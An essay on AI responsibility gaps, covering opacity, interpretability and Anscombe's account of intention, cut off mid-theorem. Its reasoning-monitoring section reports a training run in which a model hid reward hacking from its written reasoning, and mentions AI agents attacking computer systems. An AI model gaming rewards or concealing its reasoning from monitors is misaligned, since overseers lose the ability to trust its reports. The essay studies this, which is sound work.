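# Moral responsibility gaps from technical and teleological opacity in AI systems

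## What moral responsibility requires, and how AI could leave no one responsible

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and something they did that makes it fair to blame or praise them for it. Software now handles parts of decisions that people used to make alone, such as whether to grant a benefit or how to read a biopsy. When one of these decisions harms someone, it may be that no one involved with the system intended or foresaw the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: it seems that someone should be responsible for the harm, but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

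Two kinds of opacity contribute to the worry that AI could leave no one responsible. Technical opacity means that a person cannot see or understand how a system gets from input to output, as when a loan officer cannot tell why the software gave an applicant a low score. Teleological opacity (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose) means that a person cannot see what purpose an AI-mediated process serves, or whose purpose it is. For example, a worker may tag photographs without knowing whether they will train a farm robot or a weapon. Both kinds are relative to a person, since an engineer may see what a customer cannot.

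### Blame, answers and duties

A person can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be to blame. Beyond causation, "responsible" can mean at least three things. Their differences are illustrated by a case that Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own.

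Before the accident, the driver had a forward-looking duty to guard against collisions, as all drivers do. A person is blameworthy when what they intended, knew or controlled makes them a fit target of blame for a wrong. The driver did nothing wrong, so he is not blameworthy after the accident. Kiener argues that he is nonetheless answerable: he owes the child's family an account of his reasons, even if he can say only that he took care and it was not enough. Shrugging and calling it bad luck would wrong them. But David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment and concludes that the blameless driver is not answerable. If Kiener is right, someone may owe an explanation for a harm even when no one is to blame for it.

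Forward-looking duties usually attach to roles. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call these duties role-responsibilities and assign separate ones to the software engineer, the operator and the regulator. They assign no moral role-responsibilities to the AI system because, they argue, it cannot choose to act otherwise. This is the dominant view among philosophers, so the search for someone responsible turns to people and institutions.

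### The control and knowledge conditions

Most theorists accept two conditions on moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*. One, the control condition, is that the person had suitable control over what happened. A bus passenger who falls onto a stranger when the driver brakes hard lacks this control, but a passenger who shoves the stranger aside to reach a seat has it. Some accounts set a modest standard for suitable control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory, the most influential of its type, doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise, only that the action came from the person's own way of deciding and that this way of deciding is responsive to reasons.

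The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, the morally relevant facts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Fernando Rudy-Hiller imagines that John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. But if he works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign with a description of what the button did, most philosophers would call his ignorance culpable and say it doesn't excuse him.

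Philosophers disagree about how much John must foresee. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break her arm, others that he need only have believed someone might get hurt. Many define the requirement by what a person could reasonably have foreseen, rather than what they actually foresaw. The choice matters a good deal for AI, because the people involved often know that a system will make mistakes but not which ones.

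### How people make and use an AI model

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. A developer sets up a network, a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input into an output, and picks an objective function, a numerical score that training raises or lowers. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. The training program compares each prediction with the real text, shifts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. No one writes out the rules that the trained model follows. The developer then usually trains the model further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes stages of development from collecting and filtering data to monitoring after release, which different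 developers sometimes carry out. A deployer, such as a bank, makes the model available for a particular use, and a user gives it instructions, called a prompt, which steer the output without normally changing the weights. With access to tools such as a browser or a payment system, the model can work through a long task as an "agent". The objective function is distinct from anyone's purpose in building or using the model. A bank may want the model in order to cut staff costs, for example, but the score does not include staff costs.

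### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) made the original case for a gap in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary machines and the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely among alternatives in light of them. On his account, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for the results when the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so you are at fault if you burn your house down with one, but the maker is at fault if it explodes.

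His next example is a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, and no one else is responsible either. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

In another version of the case, the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of terrain, it stores a video image of the ground with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses those records to choose later routes. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the route depended on data the vehicle gathered on Mars, which were not part of the original program.

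In Matthias's elevator example, the control system in an office building learns traffic patterns by trial and error to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting and the firm loses money. The manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that the system will eventually settle into the best overall pattern, but no one can use it to predict what the elevator will do on a given morning, and a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes make mistakes. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for this particular wait, because the manufacturer could neither predict nor avert it.

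He then argues more generally that as programming moves from line-by-line code to neural networks and to programs that evolve other programs, the programmer controls less of the finished behaviour, and the environment in which the machine learns shapes more of it. Human supervision cannot restore this control where the machine has information the operator lacks or runs too fast to follow. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work. Society must therefore either do without learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

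The weak step in the argument is from "could not have predicted this wait" to "cannot be responsible for it". If the knowledge condition requires only reasonable foresight of a kind of harm, the elevator's manufacturer easily meets it, since Matthias himself says that errors are built into the method. He replies in a footnote that a statistical fact, such as 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance, does not help because it is no guarantee against error. But we don't demand a guarantee in other cases. We blame a driver who skids on bald tyres, even though the driver knew only that a skid had become more likely. In another footnote, Matthias grants that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the elevator at all. He treats this as a separate point, but for his critics it is close to the main one. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023),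 in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators who let a machine run at an unacceptable level of risk.

In Matthias's first Mars case, too, no one is responsible, but he finds nothing troubling in it, so the absence of a responsible person cannot be enough for a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that theories allow us to assign and the amount that strong intuitions demand. If a storm wrecks a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because no one seriously thinks a person should answer for it. Da Silva also reports a test from Johannes Himmelreich, which requires that the harm come from something with at least minimal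 agency and that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The elevator arguably passes, because a lift attendant who left someone on the 34th floor for half an hour would be expected to answer for it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But the control condition requires less than complete control. Dog owners do not have complete control over their dogs, yet they can still be to blame for a bite. Some current models also differ from the elevator because their developers fix the weights before release, so the models do not retrain themselves in use. Matthias's point that a neural network's weights cannot be read as a list of rules still applies, and no developer can foresee every prompt. The argument therefore depends more on opacity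 and less on learning after release than it did in 2004.

### Four gaps where Matthias saw one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there is a problem but think Matthias described a quarter of it. They distinguish these gaps:

- A culpability gap, where no one is open to fair blame for a wrong. Their example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. The chain runs through the driver, the carmaker, the firms that supplied the software, other motorists whose driving data fed the system, and the agencies that license drivers and set standards, and no one in it could individually have predicted or prevented the crash.
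- A moral accountability gap, where people become less able to explain their conduct to one another. A doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot give the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. To a large extent, neither can the people who designed it.
- A public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Discretion moves from the case worker across the desk to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not disclose why their welfare systems had failed in some US states.
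- An active responsibility gap, where people do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. An IT manager sincerely believes that her product's effect on users' privacy is not her job. Soldiers know that they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, and have had too little training to manage it.

In the terms used above, the culpability gap concerns blameworthiness, the two accountability gaps concern answerability, and the active responsibility gap concerns forward-looking duty. Only some of the causes of these gaps are technical. A bureaucracy that uses no learning software can still produce a culpability gap, because it is hard to find who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. This is known as the problem of many hands.

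Da Silva objects to grouping all these problems under one name, since they have different causes and need different remedies. For example, a rule that forces an agency to explain its software might satisfy citizens who want reasons but do nothing for a victim who wants redress. The active responsibility gap fits the label least well. A manager who never asked whether her product would hurt people has failed in a duty, and that failure may be what makes her blameworthy afterwards, so her case could close a culpability gap as easily as create one.

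Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticize the opposite extreme from Matthias's position, which they call deflationism. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, its most careful defenders, point out that we accept that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and they see no reason to treat AI differently. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers and courts have a settled idea of reasonable care for bridges, while what counts as reasonable care for AI is still in dispute. This seems right, but it also counts against Matthias, because it is too early to say that everyone met a standard of care that is still unsettled.

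### Gaps of fact and gaps of proof

"No one is responsible" can mean that no one meets the conditions for responsibility (a gap of fact), or that someone does but other people cannot work out who (a gap of proof). Matthias claims a gap of fact. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* first says that no one is responsible, then within a few lines describes the difficulty of blaming one individual, which is closer to a gap of proof. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, thinks the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective for related reasons and proposes the term "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame.

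The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how the question of whether anyone is to blame can get mixed up with the question of who is. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that one operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose someone. Her ignorance bears on whether she was to blame at all. The investigators found software errors, poor testing, inflated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of earlier accidents, and had trouble placing the blame on any single person. But many of those involved could have acted differently, and the difficulty of identifying who was to blame is no reason to think no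 one was.

Opacity can produce either kind of gap, depending on whether the system is opaque to the person acting or the person judging. When it is opaque to the person acting, the knowledge condition may fail, and the control condition with it, since it is hard to steer what one does not understand. This creates a gap of fact only if the ignorance is not culpable and no one else along the chain meets the conditions. When the system is opaque to the person judging, the actors' knowledge and control are unaffected, but the judge lacks the evidence to establish them.

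Risk scores in American courts illustrate the difference between having no one to blame and being unable to show who is to blame. A 2016 investigation showed that judges were sentencing defendants with the help of an algorithm they did not fully understand, partly because the vendor kept its workings secret. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a score wrongly counts a harmless detail against a defendant, who spends an extra year in prison as a result. If nobody at the vendor knew of the flaw or could reasonably have found it, and the judge had good grounds to trust the score, no one is blameworthy. If instead an engineer found the flaw and told a manager, who shipped the product anyway, someone is plainly blameworthy, but the defendant's lawyer cannot inspect the software or the emails and so cannot show it. The lawyer cannot tell these two cases apart, though opening the vendor's files would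 reveal the manager's decision in the second case and no one to blame in the first.

Hiding a system's purpose can likewise either give someone an excuse or only make responsibility harder to prove. A worker who tags photographs may have an excuse if she could not have known that they would train a weapon. If a court cannot establish why the company wanted the photographs, it lacks evidence, even though the executive who ordered them knew the purpose.

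## Technical opacity: when no one can see how a model reaches its output

Opening the vendor's secret files in the risk-score example would show what the manager knew, but it might not show how the model produced the score. Even the engineers who build a machine-learning model often cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Secrecy and complexity both make a system opaque, but an investigator has to deal with them differently.

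### Opaque to a particular person at a particular time

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in 2009, when writing about computer simulations in fields such as particle physics. A system is opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies this definition to machine learning. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in turning the input into the output, and counts it as epistemically relevant if the person could cite it to explain a later step or the output.

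This definition makes opacity relative to a time as well as a person, because an engineer who cannot explain an output today may be able to after a month of tests. The word "all" is too strict if taken literally, since few drivers know every relevant element of a gearbox. In practice the question is whether people know the elements they need for their own role, which is how Zednik uses the definition.

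Humphreys also described essential opacity, where a person doesn't know the relevant elements and cannot come to know them. Whether they can is a practical matter that depends on their time, money and computing power, so better tools can make an essentially opaque system less opaque. The difference between not knowing and being unable to know helps determine whether someone's ignorance is culpable, because it is fairer to blame people for not finding something out if they had the means to do so.

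### Why people cannot see, and what they cannot see

Suppose a hospital uses a model that takes a chest X-ray, writes a few lines of reasoning and gives the probability that the patient has lung cancer. It gives one patient 4%, and her doctor sends her home. A year later a new scan shows a tumour, and a radiologist can see it on the old X-ray too. Suppose also, though no one knows it yet, that many of the training images came from a clinic where nearly all the patients were healthy and having routine checks. The clinic's scanner leaves a faint mark in the corner of each image. During training the model learned to give a lower probability when the mark is present, and this patient's X-ray came from the same make of scanner.

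Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity by their cause, and all three could be present here. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when the vendor treats its code and training images as trade secrets. The second is lack of technical skill, as the doctor could not understand the code even if the vendor published it. The third comes from the scale and mathematics of machine learning, because the vendor's engineers can read the code and still be unable to say how a very large number of weights combined to give 4%. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between mathematical procedures and "human styles of semantic interpretation", a phrase that Larsson et al. (2022) quote in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*.

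Burrell separates the forms because they need different remedies. A disclosure rule or a court order can end secrecy, and an independent expert can make up for the doctor's lack of skill. These remedies don't help the engineers, who need better research tools or a simpler model. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight sources and also argues that the best remedy varies with the source.

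Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, sort opacity by what a person cannot see, rather than by why they cannot see it, as Burrell does. They object to the common view that neural networks are opaque by nature and simple rule sets are transparent. Some neuroscientists who study vision find neural networks more transparent than rule sets, because a network shows how a system built a little like a brain could see. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may find both equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism.

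In their scheme, access opacity means that a person cannot locate the relevant parts of a system or work out what those parts do. They treat Burrell's forms of opacity as causes of it, and look separately at the training data, the training procedure and the finished model. Training data can be hard to examine even when nobody hides them. There may be too many images to check, the system may have learned in an open environment such as the web, where no one can reconstruct what influenced it, or the developer may have converted the data into a numerical format that cannot be converted back. In the X-ray case, an engineer might understand the training procedure completely without ever checking which clinic the images came from.

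Semantic opacity means that a person cannot attach a meaning to what the model has stored or to the steps it performs. A hand-written program might contain the rule "if there is a nodule wider than 8 mm, refer the patient", which a doctor can read and dispute. The X-ray model contains numbers, and its steps are calculations on those numbers. Facchini and Termine consider semantic opacity logically independent of access opacity, although one can cause the other. If the vendor published every weight, outsiders would have the numbers but still not know what they meant. If the model were instead a short list of plain rules that the vendor kept secret, outsiders would be unable to see rules they could understand.

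Link opacity concerns the phenomenon being predicted more than the model itself. Facchini and Termine define it for scientific research, where a model may predict a phenomenon well but give no information about its causes, mechanisms or laws. In the training images, the scanner mark is correlated with good health but does not cause it, so moving a patient to another scanner would not change whether she has cancer. To work out what an intervention would do, or what would have happened under different conditions, a researcher needs hypotheses about causes as well as observations. Facchini and Termine say that machine-learning systems usually cannot form such hypotheses. This general claim is dated, since current language models can suggest causes and ways to test them, but a model's probability for a particular patient can still rest on correlation alone.

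### What the doctor, the developer and the patient need to know

Zednik borrows four questions from David Marr, who used them to organise explanations of how brains process information:

- What does the system do? The answer describes which outputs go with which inputs.
- Why does it do that? The answer names the features of the world that the output tracks. (This "why" does not ask what anyone wants the system for.)
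- How does it do it? The answer gives the intermediate steps.
- Where does it happen? The answer identifies the physical components that carry out the steps.

The doctor needs answers to the first two questions. In Zednik's example, a bank uses a model to assess loans. A teller who types an applicant's date of birth in the wrong order gets a meaningless result, and a loan officer who doesn't know that 0.794 means high risk can't make a sensible decision. The doctor both submits the X-ray and acts on the result, so she has to know what kind of image the model accepts and whether 4% is the chance of cancer now or over the next five years. She also has to know whether the number reflects the patient's lungs or something else in the image, but she doesn't need to know the intermediate steps.

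The patient mainly needs to know which facts about her X-ray led to the low number. Zednik thinks European data protection law supports giving this kind of answer to people subject to automated decisions, though lawyers dispute whether the law gives them any right to an explanation. The patient may also care where her scan is processed, since it could end up in a country with weaker privacy rules.

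The "how" question matters most to the developer, because changing the model's behaviour in a controlled way means finding the intermediate steps that produce it. But the developer needs an answer to the "why" question first, or they won't know that anything needs repair. The "where" question matters when hardware is at issue, for instance if investigators have to recover data from a self-driving car that no longer works after a crash.

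Zednik points out that answering "why" often involves looking at the system's surroundings rather than inside it. His example, probably apocryphal, is a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, would have shown clouds. On our patient's X-ray it might highlight the corner instead of the lung, and the doctor would see at once that something was wrong. But heatmaps help only when the highlighted parts look like something a person recognises. If a model relied on a slight change of texture across the whole image, the doctor would learn very little from its heatmap.

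So the doctor can sometimes learn what she needs to know about a model even if no one understands its inner workings. The knowledge condition requires knowledge of the morally relevant facts, and someone could learn one of these, that the model reacts to the scanner, by testing. Arguments for a responsibility gap that start from "no one knows how the model works" often leave out this possibility.

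### Why having every weight is not enough

Zednik observes that developers usually do have a model's weights and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

Models are opaque partly because their individual weights don't stand for anything. Facchini and Termine say that a weight's value has only an instrumental meaning, which is that it lets the network reduce its prediction error. The effect of a weight also depends on the inputs and the other weights. Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 3 and another by −2, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs of 1 and 2, the sum is −1 and the output is zero, and it stays zero if the first weight rises from 3 to 3.9. With inputs of 1 and 1, the output is 1, and the same change almost doubles it. In a network with billions of weights, such dependencies accumulate over many layers. Zednik concludes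 that many networks remain unpredictable even to someone who knows every value, and that one often can't tell in advance whether changing a single weight will transform the model's behaviour or leave it apparently unchanged.

A useful explanation therefore has to be at a higher level. Zednik imagines that the loan model has learned a category like "foolhardy" and puts a victim of a Ponzi scheme in it. Knowing about this category would help an engineer more than any list of weights. For the X-ray model, the engineer would look for an internal pattern that responds to the scanner mark and lowers the probability.

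Interpretability researchers look for such patterns in a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes for each input using its fixed weights. A standard method breaks the activations into components called features and labels each one by the texts that activate it most strongly, but these labels can mislead. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which the company presents as preliminary work, researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to deal with the numerical codes that web pages use for colours.

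The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect a given answer. They scored the ranking from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activated each feature most, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Given the later features each one feeds into and the output words it favours, the model's score improved to 0.355. A labelled feature is therefore only a possible cause of an output. To show that it is the cause, researchers have to intervene on it and see what changes.

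### What researchers can inspect in late 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Two leading groups therefore no longer treat a complete account of how a model works as their near-term goal. Lindsey attributes the change at Anthropic partly to harmful actions by AI systems outside the laboratory, including attacks on real computer systems, because investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

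One of the newer tools translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of a language model. Researchers leave the first copy unchanged and take an activation from it. The second copy turns the activation into a written explanation. The third copy sees only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, on the theory that a text which allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

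$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool has already helped to trace an odd behaviour back to a human mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian recurred in the explanations. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. To overcome technical opacity in the X-ray case, investigators would need to find a similar fact about how people had prepared the data.

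The method has serious limits as evidence. The training score does not reward an explanation for being true, and some explanations include invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that false claims usually still get the general theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about the input by rereading it, but they have no such check on claims about the model's internal reasoning, because no one can observe that reasoning directly. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for themes and looks for independent confirmation before fully trusting them. The method also takes a lot of computation. It writes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation it translates, so running it on an entire long transcript is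 impractical. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

The tool also requires access to a model's activations, which a hospital does not have if it uses the model only through a vendor's website. A closed model could therefore become much less opaque to its developer without becoming any less opaque to the hospital. Anthropic has released the tool's code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can apply the method to models whose weights are public.

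Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers believe that neurons can't be studied directly because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, but Cammarata argues that this belief rests on a misreading of the original evidence. In the last layer of an early image model, researchers could interpret almost no neurons. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will fire.

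Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and The Information called the research controversial in a headline. If he is right, large models will become less opaque to specialists quite soon, and a developer who says "no one could have known" in 2028 will have a weaker case than one who said it in 2020. But an investigator who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to trace which of them produced the 4% for that one X-ray.

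### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text seems to be the most direct explanation of their output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) presents evidence that training can make the text a less reliable guide to why a model gave its answer. The report analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for "reward hacking" (getting a high training score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

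*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from a training run in which a model's reasoning was exposed to a penalty. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this exposure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

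This was one small run, and the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Someone who looked for hacks by reading the reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end, when the reasoning looked cleaner. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is still useful evidence that the model took it, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that it took none, and how weak depends on how the developer trained the model. An investigator should therefore ask whether training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, directly or by accident.

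In the X-ray case, the model might write that the lungs look clear without mentioning the scanner. If the developer had rewarded reasoning that doctors rated highly, the model might have learned to write like a radiologist regardless of how it produced the number. Even without penalties, more of what investigators want to know may never appear in the text. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

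### What each form hides after a harm

Suppose the patient hires a lawyer to find out why the hospital sent her home. The most useful test is to blank out the corner of the old X-ray and run it through the model again, which an expert can do without understanding how the model works. If the probability jumps from 4% to 60%, the mark in that corner was lowering it. The expert needs the same version of the model, however, and it may be unavailable. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that outside investigators of a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents could not query the main model involved and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

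Even if the test succeeds, the model is too complex for the lawyer to trace how the mark changed the number. She can show that the mark made a difference, but she may not be able to show whether it would have done so if the tumour had been larger or elsewhere. If she can't examine the training images, she also can't show how the model came to treat the mark as a sign of health, or who chose the clinic's images and failed to check them.

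Because of semantic opacity, we cannot tell whether the model detected the tumour but gave it too little weight, or never detected it. We would want to know this about a human radiologist, because overlooking a shadow and misjudging it are different mistakes. But there may be no way to describe the model's calculations in either of these terms.

Link opacity prevents the developer from seeing, before any harm occurs, that the model's accuracy depends on a coincidence in the training images. The developer therefore does not know that the model may fail at a hospital where healthy and sick patients use the same scanner. Lack of skill can prevent the lawyer from understanding facts she already has. For example, the vendor may have given her a table showing that the model misses more tumours on images from one make of scanner, but she needs an expert to explain it.

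Secrecy hides what people did as well as what the model did. Outsiders cannot see which tests the vendor ran, whether an engineer noticed the scanner problem, or what the managers decided when they heard about it. No interpretability tool can recover those facts from the weights, but a court can order the vendor to hand over its records.

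## Teleological opacity: when people cannot see what a process is for

The vendor's records could also show what people wanted the model for, which no one could learn from the weights alone. An engineer who could follow every step from the X-ray to the 4% would still not know whether the hospital bought the model to catch more cancers or to pay for fewer scans. Philosophers have long studied the chains of reasons on which this problem depends, though "teleological opacity" is not an established term for it.

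### The man at the pump

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has put a slow poison in the source, and nobody will notice its effects until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner hopes better people will take power once the chiefs are dead, and has told the man at the pump all of this.

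Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true. He is contracting certain muscles, for example, and casting a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face. Anscombe counts an action as intentional under a description if we can ask "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for the man's reason. If he replies that he didn't know he was doing it, as he might about the shadow, the question does not apply. But for some descriptions the answer gives a wider description of the same action:

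1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is working the pump.
3. He is refilling the house's water supply.
4. He is poisoning the people in the house.

In Anscombe's view the man performs one action, and all four sentences describe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that the descriptions are linked by "because" and not just "and". He moves his arm because he is refilling the tank, but only "and" links moving his arm to casting a shadow. The chain can continue into the future, since he is poisoning the chiefs so that better people will govern. Anscombe thinks it ends when the man says what is desirable about the thing he wants, such as a good life for everyone, after which it makes no sense to ask "What for?" again.

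Now suppose the poisoner never told him. The man can follow the chain as far as refilling the tank, but beyond that he can only give a reason of his own, such as his wages. The poisoner's chain runs through the same arm movements to the death of the chiefs. Teleological opacity is the inability to follow such a chain past some point, so that a person cannot see what end a process serves or whose end it is. Someone may know one of these without the other. The man might discover that the water will kill the chiefs but not who wants them dead, or he might know who hired him but not what the pumping is for.

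Like technical opacity, teleological opacity is relative to a person. Anscombe imagines a director who puts up a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting any reports. If everyone carries out the orders, the director knows what the workers are building. The workers, however, may see every brick without knowing whether the building will be a school or a prison.

People may not see even their own purposes clearly. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) objects to Anscombe's account of intention on the grounds that people who deceive themselves can be wrong about why they act. Managers in an organisation may also want the same process for different reasons, in which case it may have no single purpose.

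### Purposes, objective functions and goals

When people use an AI system, at least five ends can differ. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple recommender system that can illustrate them. A viewer likes either comedy or drama. The system can show a video that matches this taste or an addictive one, and the viewer will watch either. The system scores 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise.

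Suppose a company deploys this system in a video app. The stated purpose is to help people find things they enjoy, but the company's actual purpose may be to sell advertising or to promote a politician whom the owner supports. The company may also not know a user's purpose, such as keeping a child quiet for an hour. Not knowing the user's purpose matters more with a general-purpose model, because a question about how to open a lock could come from a locksmith or a burglar.

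In the example, the objective function is to maximise watching. Developers can read this function, though outsiders may not be able to. It does not determine how the system will behave, because always matching the viewer's taste and always showing addictive videos both earn a perfect score. An auditor who had seen only the objective function would not know which of these the system had learned to do.

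An objective function can also fail to capture what its designers wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It used a bug that earned it a high score for crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. The designers could have read the whole objective function without foreseeing this behavior.

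The fifth end is a goal that the system acquires in training, which can also differ from the objective function. In the video game CoinRun, a character has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the system ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, which in training had always earned the reward for the coin. A developer who knew the objective function and had chosen it honestly could still have been wrong about the system's goal.

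### Why behaviour does not reveal what an agent wants

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we cannot infer the goals of a person or system from behavior without further assumptions, however long we watch. They study how to infer what humans want, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

Their set-up has three parts. A policy $\pi$ gives the action that the agent takes in each situation. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the agent wants it. (It need not be the objective function from anyone's training run.) A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is:

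$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every reward function } R, \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi.$$

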